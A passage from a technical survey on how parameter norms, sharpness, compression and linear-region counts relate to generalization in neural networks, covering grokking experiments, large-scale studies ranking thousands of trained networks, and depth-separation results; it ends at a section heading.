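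The theorem is about the smallest norm, which training may not reach. Musat shows that weight decay of the right strength would compress the data almost as well as the best program, but only at the global minimum of the penalized loss. The result also doesn't carry over easily to random small weights. If we make these networks ever larger and draw their weights independently, either almost none of them has a small norm or almost none ever produces output.

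Jacot (2026), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, measures simplicity by the size of a circuit instead, counting the AND, OR and NOT gates needed to compute a function to within an error ε. In place of the parameter norm, Jacot adds up the absolute weights and counts a weight for more if the output is more sensitive to it. A simplified version of the measure is

R = Σᵢ |θᵢ| · (typical size of ∂f/∂θᵢ).

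If R is small, we can delete most of the network's connections without changing its output much. Keeping about R²/ε² connections is enough for an error of ε.

Rescaling the weights without changing the function leaves R unchanged. For the earlier network that computes 6·max(0, x), R is 12 times the typical size of max(0, x), whether the weights are 2 and 3 or 20 and 0.3. But adding the earlier cancelling pair raises that factor from 12 to 212, even though the function stays the same. So R, like the other norms, can measure the function only if we take its smallest value over all weights that compute that function.

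Jacot proved upper and lower bounds that relate a more complicated version of R to circuit size in residual networks. The bounds also depend on how smooth the function is, and they don't quite match. In the worst case, translating a circuit into a network and back squares the number of gates. So if the smallest circuit has 1,000 gates, minimizing this version of R guarantees only a circuit with at most about a million gates.

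The main application is to functions that are hard to compute accurately, those whose gate count grows faster than 1/ε². Jacot showed that mixtures of such functions need circuits at most a constant factor larger than the functions themselves need. This could help prove that gradient descent finds a nearly minimal network, but nobody has proved it yet. Ordinary weight decay also penalizes a different quantity.

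### Networks that generalize late

In some experiments, the weight norm falls as a network moves from memorizing to a general rule. In 2022 Power and colleagues trained small networks on tasks such as addition modulo a prime p, where the answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 59, for example, 40 and 30 give 11. The networks soon fitted all their training examples but failed on pairs they hadn't seen. Much later, their accuracy on those unseen pairs rose sharply. This delayed generalization is known as grokking.

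The architecture and the training examples stay the same throughout such a run, so parameter counts can't explain the improvement. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) proposed in *Omnigrok* that the weight norm explains it. They held the norm at various fixed values by rescaling the weights after every step. The training loss was typically an L-shaped function of the norm, high at small norms and close to zero above a certain norm. The test loss was typically U-shaped, with its minimum at an intermediate norm, w꜀.

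A network that starts with a large norm w₀ therefore quickly finds a nearby solution that fits the training data but doesn't generalize. The training loss is almost flat there, so weight decay is the main force still moving the weights. It shrinks the norm exponentially, which takes a time of about

t ≈ log(w₀/w꜀) / λ

to reach w꜀, where λ is the strength of the weight decay. Halving the weight decay should double the delay.

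Liu and colleagues first tested this on a small network that learned to imitate another network from 100 examples. When its starting weights were twice the usual size, it failed to generalize without weight decay, generalized late with a little, and generalized sooner with more. Weight decay didn't affect how long the network took to fit the training data, but the time it took to generalize was inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay. The network always generalized quickly when its starting weights were half the usual size.

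They also produced grokking in tasks where it doesn't normally occur. For MNIST, they cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarged the starting weights. Similar changes delayed generalization for film reviews and molecular properties, though less dramatically. They almost eliminated grokking in a transformer that learned addition modulo 113 by starting its weights at 0.8 times their usual norm and holding the norm there. Training and test accuracy then rose together.

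These experiments show that changing the norm can create or remove the delay. Liu and colleagues say the U-shape is common in practice but that they can't prove it in general. The molecule network is an exception to the weight-decay explanation, since it generalized late without weight decay. *Omnigrok* attributes this to other effects of training that act like a penalty.

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) gives upper and lower bounds of the same form for the delay, with the norms of the memorizing and generalizing solutions in place of w₀ and w꜀. Across 293 training runs on modular arithmetic and a related task, the delay correlated with the logarithm of the norm ratio, as predicted, with a coefficient of 0.91.

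### Why a general rule needs less norm

This doesn't explain why the generalizing solution should have the smaller norm. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, treat the network as a mixture of two mechanisms, which they call circuits. One memorizes the training examples, and the other applies a general rule. A circuit is efficient if it produces large scores from a small parameter norm, so efficiency is roughly the margin divided by the norm.

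The cross-entropy loss favours larger scores, while weight decay favours smaller weights. Together they shift weight norm from the less efficient circuit to the more efficient one. Grokking occurs if the general circuit is more efficient but takes longer to learn. Varma and colleagues simulated two adjustable circuits and found that test loss never fell when the general circuit was the less efficient one, and that it fell without delay when both circuits were learned at the same speed.

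Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. A memorizing circuit needs extra norm for nearly every new example, while a circuit that implements the rule does not. Suppose, for illustration, that memorizing D examples takes a squared norm of D and the rule always takes 500. Memorizing then takes a smaller squared norm than the rule for 300 examples, but twice as large a one for 1,000. Varma and colleagues measured both kinds of circuit at various dataset sizes and found that memorizing circuits became less efficient as the dataset grew, while the efficiency of rule-based circuits stayed roughly constant.

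They also used the theory to predict two effects that they believe nobody had reported before. If a network has already learned the rule and then continues training on fewer examples than the critical number, it should return to memorizing. This happened, and test accuracy fell again. With close to the critical number of examples, the two circuits should end up about equally strong. In one such network, test accuracy did improve late in training, but only to 83 percent.

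The return to memorizing is particularly good evidence for the theory. Networks often forget old material when they train on new examples, but here a smaller dataset was enough to cause the change. The experiments don't show that every network with a small norm has found a general rule, though. The theory itself implies that below the critical number of examples, the memorizing solution has the smaller norm.

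### Late generalization with a growing norm

Grokking can also occur while the parameter norm rises. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay. The network generalized late, and its norm increased during training. The same happened in a regression task with plain gradient descent and no regularization.

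They explain the delay by how much the network changes its internal features. Early in training, the weights may stay so close to their starting values w₀ that

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀),

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Such "lazy" training amounts to fitting a linear model with fixed features. If those features don't suit the task, the network can fit its training data but not generalize. It generalizes only later, when it has learned better features.

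In the regression task, the label is the square of one particular combination of D inputs. A lazy model needs on the order of D² examples to learn this, while a network that learns features needs on the order of D. With a sample size between the two, a network that starts out lazy can fit the training data first and learn the pattern later. With unlimited data there would be no delay, because training and test loss would fall together.

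This suggests that laziness, rather than the weight norm itself, may have delayed generalization in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, since large starting weights make a network lazy. Kumar and colleagues separated the two by multiplying the network's output by a constant. Larger constants, which make training lazier without enlarging the starting weights, lengthened the delay, and small constants removed it. Adjusting the output scale also removed grokking in a one-layer transformer that earlier researchers had used to study modular addition.

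Weight decay can still matter in this account. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses training as a fast phase that ends at the lazy solution, then a slow phase that reduces the norm while the network still fits the data. Without weight decay, the transition tends to come much later and be less sharp.

### Holding the norm in place

None of this shows how much the norm itself matters during training. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) noted that many researchers had seen the norm and grokking change together, but described the causal relationship as unclear. Khanh, Viet and colleagues tested this relationship in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) by holding the norm at chosen values throughout training.

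They first let two-layer networks train freely on addition modulo 59 with a fixed weight decay. The networks always generalized at nearly the same norm, between 54.8 and 56.4, whether they had trained on 30 percent of the number pairs or 65 percent. This looks like a threshold that the norm must reach. But when Khanh and colleagues held the norm above or below this value, the networks still generalized. Only the time they needed changed, in proportion to

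e^(7.5ρ),

where ρ is the held norm divided by the usual norm at grokking. Raising the held norm from 100 to 110 percent of its usual value therefore roughly doubles the time. An experimenter who stops training too early could mistake such a delay for a failure to generalize.

The intervention had to be sustained to have much effect. When Khanh and colleagues rescaled the weights only once, training soon restored the norm, and the time to generalize stayed within about 15 percent of its usual value.

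These results support part of the norm explanation, because a smaller norm speeds up generalization. But a small norm isn't necessary, since networks held above the usual norm still learned the rule. The delay grew roughly exponentially with the norm between 85 and 115 percent of the usual value, but more slowly above about 125 percent.

A larger norm also makes each training step smaller relative to the weights. Khanh and colleagues report that Lyle and colleagues see this relative step size as the real cause of the transition. However, in the experiments that held the norm at a set value, changing that value altered the time to generalize about 19-fold, while changing the learning rate altered it only about twofold. Relative step size is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation in these networks.

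The effect also depends on the architecture. A small attention network without normalization layers followed the same kind of law, but with an exponent of about 15 instead of 7.5. Layer normalization changed the effect because it makes the output insensitive to the scale of many weights. With layer normalization, the total norm no longer had a consistent value at grokking, although the norm of the output matrix did.

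Khanh and colleagues claim that the norm controls the timing only where it sets the scale of the function. They cite findings from other settings where the norm seems to matter less. Golechha observed grokking on images and film reviews with no weight decay and a rising norm. Minegishi and colleagues found sparse networks that generalized faster than dense networks of the same norm. Notsawo and colleagues produced grokking with penalties that favoured sparse or low-rank weights, and the ordinary norm often grew as the networks generalized.

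### Simplicity that the norm misses

If penalties on different properties can all produce grokking, the norm may be only one sign of a simpler solution. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, measured simplicity by how far they could compress a network. They replaced weight matrices with lower-rank approximations where this saved space and rounded the weights to a coarse grid, keeping the change in training loss below a set tolerance. They then compressed the result with the standard program bzip2 and took the smallest file size they could find as the network's complexity.

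The approximation and rounding are necessary because the weights contain a lot of random detail left over from initialization and training. Compressing the raw weights gave an almost constant file size throughout training. The full procedure made the files 30 to 40 times smaller, and their size clearly changed during training.

DeMoss and colleagues trained small transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. With regularization, the networks' complexity rose as they memorized the training examples and fell as they generalized. Without regularization, the networks never generalized during the experiment, and their complexity mostly stayed high.

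They give a simple reason why a small norm doesn't guarantee low complexity. A positive weight with a maximum size m and a precision δ can store

log₂(m/δ) bits.

With m = 1 and δ = 0.001, that is about 10 bits. Weight decay reduces m, but if m falls to 0.1 while the network uses differences as small as 0.0001, the weight still stores about 10 bits. Musat's theorem fixes δ, so the smallest norm can track program length in that setting. In ordinary training the useful precision can change, so the norm alone doesn't limit how much information the weights contain.

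DeMoss and colleagues therefore combined weight decay with two other methods. They added random noise to the weights during training, which prevents the network from relying on very small differences in their values. They also penalized spectral entropy, which is high when a matrix stretches vectors about equally in many directions and low when it acts mainly along a few. Networks trained with weight decay alone also generalized, but those trained with all three methods compressed to smaller files.

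Their results don't show whether lower complexity causes generalization, because the same regularization could produce both. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) comes closer to separating complexity from the norm. It reports that in an experiment with a norm-matched control, a fall in spectral entropy, not a change in the norm, immediately preceded generalization.

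## Testing the measures on thousands of trained networks

In the grokking experiments, a smaller norm made a network generalize sooner. To test whether, among many separately trained networks, those with smaller norms also do better on new data, researchers train hundreds or thousands of networks with different settings, compute a complexity measure for each, and check whether it ranks them in the same order as their generalization gaps. In the first very large study of this kind, several well-known norms ranked the networks in the wrong order. Later work suggests that how well a norm predicts generalization depends heavily on which networks are compared, and that norms work better when combined with a measure of sharpness.

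### Comparing two rankings

The usual score is Kendall's rank correlation coefficient, τ. Take every possible pair of networks. A pair agrees if the network with the larger measure also has the larger gap, and disagrees if it has the smaller gap. Then

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs.

The coefficient is 1 if the two rankings are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

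Suppose four networks have gaps of 5, 8, 11 and 15 percentage points, and a measure gives them values of 20, 30, 25 and 40. The measure orders five of the six pairs correctly and reverses the pair with gaps of 8 and 11, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Without ties, the share of pairs in the wrong order is (1 − τ)/2, which is one in six here.

Because τ depends only on order, even a vacuous bound can score well.

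### Why a high score can mislead

Jiang and colleagues found that a measure can get a high τ for trivial reasons. In their collection, a measure that ranked networks by depth, and networks of equal depth at random, would score 0.362, even though it uses nothing the networks learned. It would score this high because about two thirds of all pairs differed in depth, and in roughly three quarters of those the deeper network had the smaller gap.

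They therefore added a controlled score that varies one hyperparameter at a time. For depth, for example, it compares only networks that have the same batch size, learning rate and so on, computes τ within each such group, and averages over the groups. This gives one value ψ for each of the seven hyperparameters, and the controlled score is their average:

Ψ = (ψ₁ + ψ₂ + … + ψ₇) / 7.

The depth-only measure has a controlled score of 0.11. When any of the other six hyperparameters varies, all the networks in a group have the same depth, so the measure ranks them at random. Even a perfect result for depth would contribute only 1/7, or about 0.14.

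A further test uses conditional mutual information. Suppose we already know some of the hyperparameters of two networks. The test measures how much finding out which network has the larger complexity then helps us predict which has the larger gap. The score is 0 if it doesn't help and 1 if it lets us predict with certainty. Jiang and colleagues computed the score for every choice of up to two known hyperparameters and kept the lowest. The depth-only measure would score 0, because it adds nothing once we know the depths. But the test ignores direction, so a measure that ranks every pair backwards scores as well as one that ranks every pair correctly.

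### The 2019 study

Jiang and colleagues trained 2,187 networks on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, one for every combination of three values for each of seven hyperparameters: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimizer. They repeated this five times and also trained a set on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. In total they trained more than 10,000 networks and tested more than 40 measures.

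Jiang and colleagues stopped training each network when its cross-entropy loss reached 0.01, not after a fixed number of steps. With a fixed number of steps, some networks would have fitted the training data more closely than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted the generalization gap. They left out data augmentation for a similar reason. Networks trained with augmentation generalize better but often can't reach the target loss, so any measure that reflects the training loss would have differed between networks trained with and without it. All the networks used batch normalization, which they folded into the weights before computing any measure.

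The table gives some of their results for CIFAR-10. The last column is the value of ψ for depth.

| Measure | Overall score (τ) | Controlled score (Ψ) | Depth only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 | −0.909 |
| Parameter norm | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.330 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.934 |
| Spectral complexity | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.908 |
| Frobenius product | −0.297 | 0.117 | −0.909 |
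| Frobenius product, adjusted for depth | 0.418 | 0.378 | 0.913 |
| Best sharpness measure | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.824 |

Networks with more parameters tended to have smaller generalization gaps, the opposite of what capacity theory suggests. The number of parameters changes only with depth and width, for which its scores were −0.909 and −0.171. Its score for each of the other five hyperparameters is zero, so the average over all seven is −0.154.

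The parameter norm was almost useless for predicting generalization. The final training loss had a controlled score of 0.147, almost three times that of the norm, even though all the networks stopped training at nearly the same loss.

The spectral complexity did far worse than chance. Its score was negative for all seven hyperparameters, and its controlled score of −0.434 means it put about 72 percent of the pairs in the wrong order. Using the starting weights instead of zeros as reference matrices lowered the controlled score further, to −0.508. Because conditional mutual information ignores direction, the spectral complexity had one of the better results on that test, 0.036, compared with 0.004 for the parameter norm. Much of its information came from depth. Reversing its ranking would give a moderately good predictor for these networks, but nothing in the theory behind it explains why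 larger spectral norms should help.

Dropout accounts for part of the failure. More dropout usually reduces the generalization gap, but networks trained with more of it had larger parameter norms and spectral complexity (ψ was −0.516 and −0.762, respectively). Jiang and colleagues suggest that dropout may make the norms grow by adding randomness to training.

The rescaling symmetry may be another reason for the parameter norm's low score. Balancing the d layers, so that they all have the same Frobenius norm, reduces the squared parameter norm (ignoring biases) to

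d · (‖W₁‖_F² · ‖W₂‖_F² · … · ‖W_d‖_F²)^(1/d).

For the earlier network with weights 2 and 3, this is 2√(4 × 9) = 12, the minimum found before. The same quantity appears in the table as the depth-adjusted Frobenius product. Its controlled score is 0.378, compared with 0.052 for the unbalanced parameter norm. The adjusted and plain products rank networks of equal depth identically. They differ only in how they compare networks of different depths, but that changes the overall score from −0.297 for the plain product to 0.418 for the adjusted one. A poor score for "the norm" may therefore reflect how one combines the layers more than the size of the weights.

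The results for SVHN were broadly similar. The parameter norm had a controlled score of 0.123, the path norm 0.294 and the spectral complexity −0.329. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only fairly small convolutional networks (the standard design for images) on two image datasets. They call their controlled score a small step towards identifying causes.

### Sharpness

The best-performing measure in the study was a form of sharpness, which is how much perturbing the weights raises the training loss. One can average this increase over random changes to the weights or search for the direction that raises the loss most.

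The size of a change to a weight is meaningful only relative to the size of the weight. A network with weights 2 and 3 computes 6·max(0, x), and so does one with weights 20 and 0.3. Adding 0.1 to each weight raises the slope to 2.1 × 3.1 = 6.51 in the first network and 20.1 × 0.4 = 8.04 in the second, so the same function looks sharper in the second. Increasing each weight by 10 percent instead raises the slope to 7.26 in both.

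Jiang and colleagues' best measure uses proportional changes of this kind. It is the inverse of how large the worst-case change must be, relative to each weight, to raise the training error to 10 percent. For comparison, they also ranked the networks by their true gaps plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. This noisy ranking had a controlled score of 0.487, slightly below the sharpness measure's 0.516, but its overall score was much higher, at 0.714 compared with 0.484.

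Neyshabur and colleagues argued in 2017 that sharpness has to be combined with the size of the weights. The 2019 study gave this little support. A bound that multiplies worst-case sharpness by the parameter norm had a controlled score of 0.398, compared with 0.406 without the norm.

### Average success and worst-case failure

A controlled score of 0.5 means that a measure puts about a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order. These errors could be spread evenly across all situations, or the measure could be always right in most situations and always wrong in the rest. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argued that average scores don't distinguish these cases, and that a theory of generalization should be judged by how it performs in the situations where it does worst.

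They varied the learning rate, depth, width, dataset and number of training examples. For each comparison, they took two settings that differed in only one of these, such as two layers and three layers, and trained ten networks with each. This gave 100 pairs of networks, and they recorded the share that each measure ranked in the wrong order. They discarded comparisons in which the difference in generalization gap was too small to distinguish from random variation. This filter had the largest effect on width, where only 328 of 4,000 comparisons remained, because making these large networks wider hardly changed their gaps.

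They tested 24 measures on about 1.6 million pairs. Every measure got all the pairs wrong in at least one comparison. Judging a measure by its worst result among thousands of comparisons is severe, but many of the failures were not isolated. When depth varied, most measures failed in most comparisons. One sharpness-based measure did well when networks grew from three layers to four but failed completely when they grew from four to five. Nearly all of that measure's failures were on CIFAR-10.

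In the study by Dziugaite and colleagues, norms best predicted the effect of the learning rate. In the 2019 study, by contrast, spectral complexity scored −0.665 for the learning rate. Dziugaite and colleagues warn against comparing the two studies directly, because the hyperparameter ranges differed and most of the 2019 networks used dropout, while theirs did not. Even so, both studies found that, on average, the path norm and some sharpness measures did well and spectral measures did poorly.

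They also explain why a norm can predict the gap without causing it. A support vector machine is a linear classifier with the smallest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Theory gives an upper bound on its error that grows with the length of this vector, and the bound may be accurate. But if we double the vector after training, the bound rises while the error stays the same. The norm results from how the data and the training method interact, so a measure like this can work well for networks trained in the usual way and fail when someone changes the norm by other means.

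### Norms that grow with the training set

More training data normally reduces the generalization gap, so a bound on the gap should shrink as the training set grows. Norm-based bounds divide a norm of the trained weights by the square root of the number of examples, m. This doesn't guarantee that the bound shrinks, because the norm can also grow with m.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured this growth in five-layer networks with 1,024 units per layer. They trained the networks on different numbers of MNIST digits, one example at a time, until 99 percent of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. The table shows how each quantity changed with the number of training examples, m, and the change this rate implies for ten times as much data.

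| Quantity | Growth with m | Effect of ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | m^(−0.43) | falls to 37 percent of its value |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | at least m^0.4 | grows at least 2.5-fold |
| Product of spectral norms | m | grows 10-fold |
| Two norm-based bounds on the error | at least m^0.68 | grow at least 4.8-fold |

The two bounds, one of which is the spectral bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, therefore got worse as the networks got better. Apart from their norms, both are proportional to 1/√m, so the norms must have contributed a factor of at least m^1.18. Counting parameters works better in this respect, because the VC bound for a fixed architecture always shrinks as 1/√m, even if it starts out very large.

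A larger margin γ in the bounds didn't remove the growth. Cross-entropy loss, which keeps pushing weights upwards, wasn't the only cause, because the distance from the starting weights also grew with a squared-error loss. The bounds behaved better with larger batches. Dziugaite and colleagues found that most measures correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set, and that measures based on Frobenius norms sometimes failed, mostly in shallow, narrow networks. The problem therefore occurs in some settings but not all, and it concerns comparisons between training sets of different sizes. A norm that fails in those comparisons might still correctly rank networks trained on the same data.

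### A public competition

Few research groups can train thousands of networks for a test like this. Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, describe a contest called Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning (PGDL), for which the organizers trained the networks. Participants submitted code that took a trained network and its training data and returned a number, which was supposed to be larger for networks with larger generalization gaps. The organizers ran the code on their own server.

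The competition had eight tasks, each with its own collection of networks. Participants could download the networks for two tasks, which used CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Scores on two more tasks determined the public leaderboard, and scores on four private tasks determined the winner. The private tasks included photographs of flowers, pets and clothing, so a measure tuned to the public datasets could easily fail. The organizers also removed dropout layers and didn't reveal the optimizer.

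Within each task, the networks varied in hyperparameters such as depth, width, dropout, weight decay and batch size. All had close to 100 percent training accuracy, but even networks with the same architecture could differ by up to 20 points in test accuracy. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) points out that ranking such networks by generalization gap is equivalent to ranking them by test accuracy.

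The organizers scored entries by conditional mutual information instead of Kendall's coefficient, on a scale up to 100. *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (Natekar and Sharma, 2020) reports scores for some traditional measures on the CIFAR-10 and SVHN tasks. The VC dimension scored 0.00 on both, as expected, since it adds no information once the architecture is known. The product of spectral norms divided by the margin scored 1.54 on CIFAR-10 and 5.13 on SVHN, and the Frobenius product divided by the margin scored 2.84 and 4.92. Sharpness scored 1.77 and 15.85.

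Natekar and Sharma won the competition with a measure that doesn't use the size of the weights. It combines how tightly images of the same class cluster inside the network, relative to the distance between classes, with how often the network misclassifies a blend of two training images from the same class. The measure scored between 9.24 and 43.99 on the four private tasks and 32.05 on SVHN, but 0.00 on the public CIFAR-10 task, so it was no help for that collection of networks. The organizers later released the networks, and other researchers have used them to test further measures, including fragmentation.

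### Combining curvature with noise

All these tests ask whether a single number can rank networks. Some researchers have tried to improve that number by building it from two properties of the loss. Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, tested a classical formula from 1976 that estimates the gap from

trace(H⁻¹C),

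where H is the Hessian of the loss and C measures how much the gradient varies from one example to another. (The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.) Suppose that both matrices are diagonal. A direction with curvature 4 and noise 1 then adds 0.25, while a flatter direction with curvature 0.5 and the same noise adds 2. If H and C are equal, every direction adds 1 and the total is the number of parameters, so the formula is another kind of effective parameter count.

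They trained more than 5,000 networks with 12 architectures on four datasets. They had to approximate the formula for all but tiny networks, because the exact calculation would need nearly 200 terabytes of memory even for a small eight-layer image network. The estimates correlated well with the gap when training was close to the lazy regime described earlier, in which a network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Outside that regime, the correlation disappeared. This matches the theory, because the formula assumes a single best setting of the weights, and a network that learns new features generally doesn't have one.

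### Sharpness and complexity as a pair

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, avoided choosing a formula altogether. They kept sharpness and complexity as two separate numbers and tested only one prediction: if one network is lower than another on both, it should have the smaller gap. If it is lower on one and higher on the other, they make no prediction. Their score is

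contradiction rate = pairs in which the network lower on both has the larger gap / pairs in which one network is lower on both.

Two measures unrelated to the gap would have a rate of about 50 percent.

For sharpness, they used the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature in all directions, and its largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the steepest direction. In both cases they scaled each direction by the size of the weight, so that rescaling layers makes no difference. The Hessian describes only infinitesimally small changes, so they also computed versions with finite ones. The finite version of the trace is

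average of [loss(w + σε) − loss(w)] / σ²,

where each entry of ε is a random number multiplied by the size of the corresponding weight. As σ approaches zero, this approaches half the ordinary trace. They mostly used σ = 0.5, which typically changes a weight by about half its own size.

The complexity measures were the parameter norm, the path norm, the product of spectral norms and a "function norm" computed from the network's outputs. The function norm takes the scores for a fixed set of images, subtracts each image's average score, squares the results, adds them up and takes the square root. An image with scores of 5, 1 and 0 has an average of 2, so it contributes 3² + (−1)² + (−2)² = 14 to the sum. The average is subtracted because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the predicted probabilities. Unlike the weight norms, the function norm is the same for any two networks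 that compute the same function, even if they differ by rescaled layers, copied units or cancelling pairs.

Their main test pooled 152 networks of four architectures, all trained on CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The architectures were ResNet18 and VGG13, each with and without batch normalization. The table shows the contradiction rates in percent.

| Complexity measure | With the Hessian trace | With the finite version |
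|---|---|---|
| Parameter norm | 65.6 | 29.9 |
| Path norm | 70.1 | 36.8 |
| Spectral product | 66.8 | 28.2 |
| Function norm | 4.1 | 2.1 |

With the ordinary trace, all three weight norms did worse than chance. Using finite changes improved their results a great deal, but the function norm did far better in both columns. Measuring sharpness by the largest eigenvalue instead of the trace made little difference.

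Much of the parameter norm's high contradiction rate came from comparing different architectures. With finite changes, the rate was between 3.0 and 6.0 percent within each of the four architectures, but 29.9 percent when they were pooled. When Cheng and colleagues pooled only networks with batch normalization (ResNet18, VGG13 and a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100), the rate was 9.2 percent. Norms evidently aren't comparable between networks with and without normalization.

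The parameter norm had its best results in that WideResNet, a residual network with wide layers. In the networks of this type trained with SGD, its contradiction rate was 1.5 to 2.4 percent for all four kinds of sharpness, about as low as the function norm's. Cheng and colleagues suggest that SGD with weight decay keeps the layers balanced, so rescaling causes little distortion. That would also fit the balanced norm's higher score in the 2019 study.

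The function norm was less reliable when ResNet18 networks were trained with the AdamW optimizer, a popular alternative to SGD. Its contradiction rate was 44.1 percent with the Hessian trace, but only 3.6 percent with the finite version.

### How much the low rates mean

A low contradiction rate may cover only a small part of the comparisons. For the 30 ResNet18 networks trained with SGD, the Hessian trace and the function norm had a rate of 1.2 percent. But alone, the trace puts 241 of the 435 pairs in the wrong order, and the function norm 112. If both are wrong about only one pair, they conflict on 240 + 111 = 351 pairs and make a joint prediction on the other 84. The 1.2 percent rate is one error in those 84, and the method makes no prediction for four fifths of the pairs. The finite version of the trace is much more useful, because the same calculation gives about 273 joint predictions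 with four errors.

Cheng and colleagues' main claim about earlier work is that the combined measures in the 2019 study did poorly partly because a fixed formula combined sharpness and complexity into one number, which lost information. That is plausible, but the contradiction rates can't establish it, because the combined measures had to rank every pair while the new test skips the difficult ones, and the two studies used different collections of networks.

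Their regressions are better evidence because they use every network. In the pool of 152, a weighted sum of finite sharpness and function norm accounted for 88 percent of the variation in the gap. Replacing the function norm with the parameter norm reduced this to 17 percent. A single number can therefore work well if one fits the weights in the sum to the data and measures complexity on the function. The problem may lie more with the earlier study's particular formulas and norms than with combining two factors.

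The function norm's success should also be interpreted with some caution, because Cheng and colleagues measured the gap in loss, whereas the 2019 study measured the gap in classification error. Doubling all of a network's scores doubles its function norm and increases the loss on images it confidently gets wrong, but doesn't change any predicted label. With two classes and a margin of −5, for example, doubling the scores raises the loss from about 5 to about 10. The gap in loss then grows even though the network makes no more mistakes. The function norm may therefore partly predict overconfidence rather than how often a network is wrong.

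No combination of measures worked well for one group of networks, the WideResNets trained on CIFAR-100 without batch normalization. The lowest contradiction rate for any pair of measures was 27.7 percent. The function norm alone put 29.1 percent of network pairs in the wrong order, so adding sharpness hardly helped. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether explaining these networks requires better measurements of the same two factors or a third factor.

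## Measuring how much the learned function bends

The function norm predicted the generalization gap better than the weight norms did, but it uses only a network's scores at a fixed set of images, not how the scores change between them. A ReLU network's function consists of straight pieces that meet at bends, so researchers have also measured complexity by counting the pieces. Trained networks have far fewer pieces along a line or plane than their architecture allows. However, the number of pieces correlates poorly with test error, and measures that account for the size of the bends do better.

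### Folding the input

The pieces are the linear regions mentioned earlier, within which no ReLU unit switches on or off. They are intervals if the network takes one number as input and polygons if it takes two.

In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each unit switches along a straight line in the plane. N such lines normally cut the plane into

1 + N + N(N − 1)/2

regions, which is 4,657 for 96 units. Units in later layers receive inputs that earlier layers have already bent, so they can cut the plane more often. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, proved that with d inputs and L hidden layers of n units, the largest possible number of regions is at least

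⌊n/d⌋^(d(L − 1)) × (number of regions for one layer of n units),

where ⌊n/d⌋ is n/d rounded down. If we arrange the 96 units in three layers of 32, this gives 16⁴ × 529, or about 34.7 million.

The proof uses layers that fold the input space, so that whatever the next layer computes appears once in every fold. The simplest example comes from Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*. For inputs between 0 and 1, two ReLU units can compute

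fold(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − 1/2),

which rises from 0 to 1 and returns to 0. If we apply the same fold to its own output, the second copy receives values that go from 0 to 1 and back, so it draws its tent twice. L folds therefore produce a sawtooth with 2ᴸ linear pieces. Ten folds need 20 units and give 1,024 pieces. A network with one hidden layer would need 1,023 units, because each unit adds at most one bend.

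Telgarsky turned this into a classification problem in which 2ᵏ evenly spaced points have alternating labels. For k = 23, a network with 46 layers of two units each labels all 8.4 million points correctly. Any network with two layers of at most 512 units each gets at least a sixth of them wrong.

But the sawtooth needs precise weights. A fold adds a bend to a piece only if that piece passes through the value 1/2. In the exact construction, every piece runs between 0 and 1, so each fold doubles the number of pieces. If the slopes are 1.8 instead of 2, the tent peaks at 0.9, and after four folds the two middle pieces of the graph run only between 0.583 and 0.9. The fifth fold can't bend them, so it gives 30 pieces instead of 32. In the long run, each fold multiplies the number of pieces by about 1.8, and after 20 folds most of the exact construction's million pieces are missing.

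Random errors do similar damage. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a sawtooth network with 2ⁿ teeth and 3n + 4 units, which severely reduced the number of pieces. Montúfar and colleagues point out that a small enough change removes no regions, because every region has some volume. Weight settings with very many regions therefore have a nonzero probability, though it may be tiny. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that the sawtooth result doesn't prove that training would find such a compact solution, or that practical tasks have this structure.

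Depth also helps less if we measure a network by the size of its weights. After ten folds the slope is 1,024, and each of the 1,023 bends changes it by 2,048. In a network with one hidden layer and input weights of 1, the absolute values of the output weights would have to add up to about 2.1 million. Nakhleh and Nowak (2026) proved in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* that for functions of one input, extra layers can lower this kind of measure, which corresponds to the ℓ₁ path norm for ReLU networks, by at most a constant factor. A deep network that represents the sawtooth with few units therefore still has a large norm.

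### Counting regions before and after training

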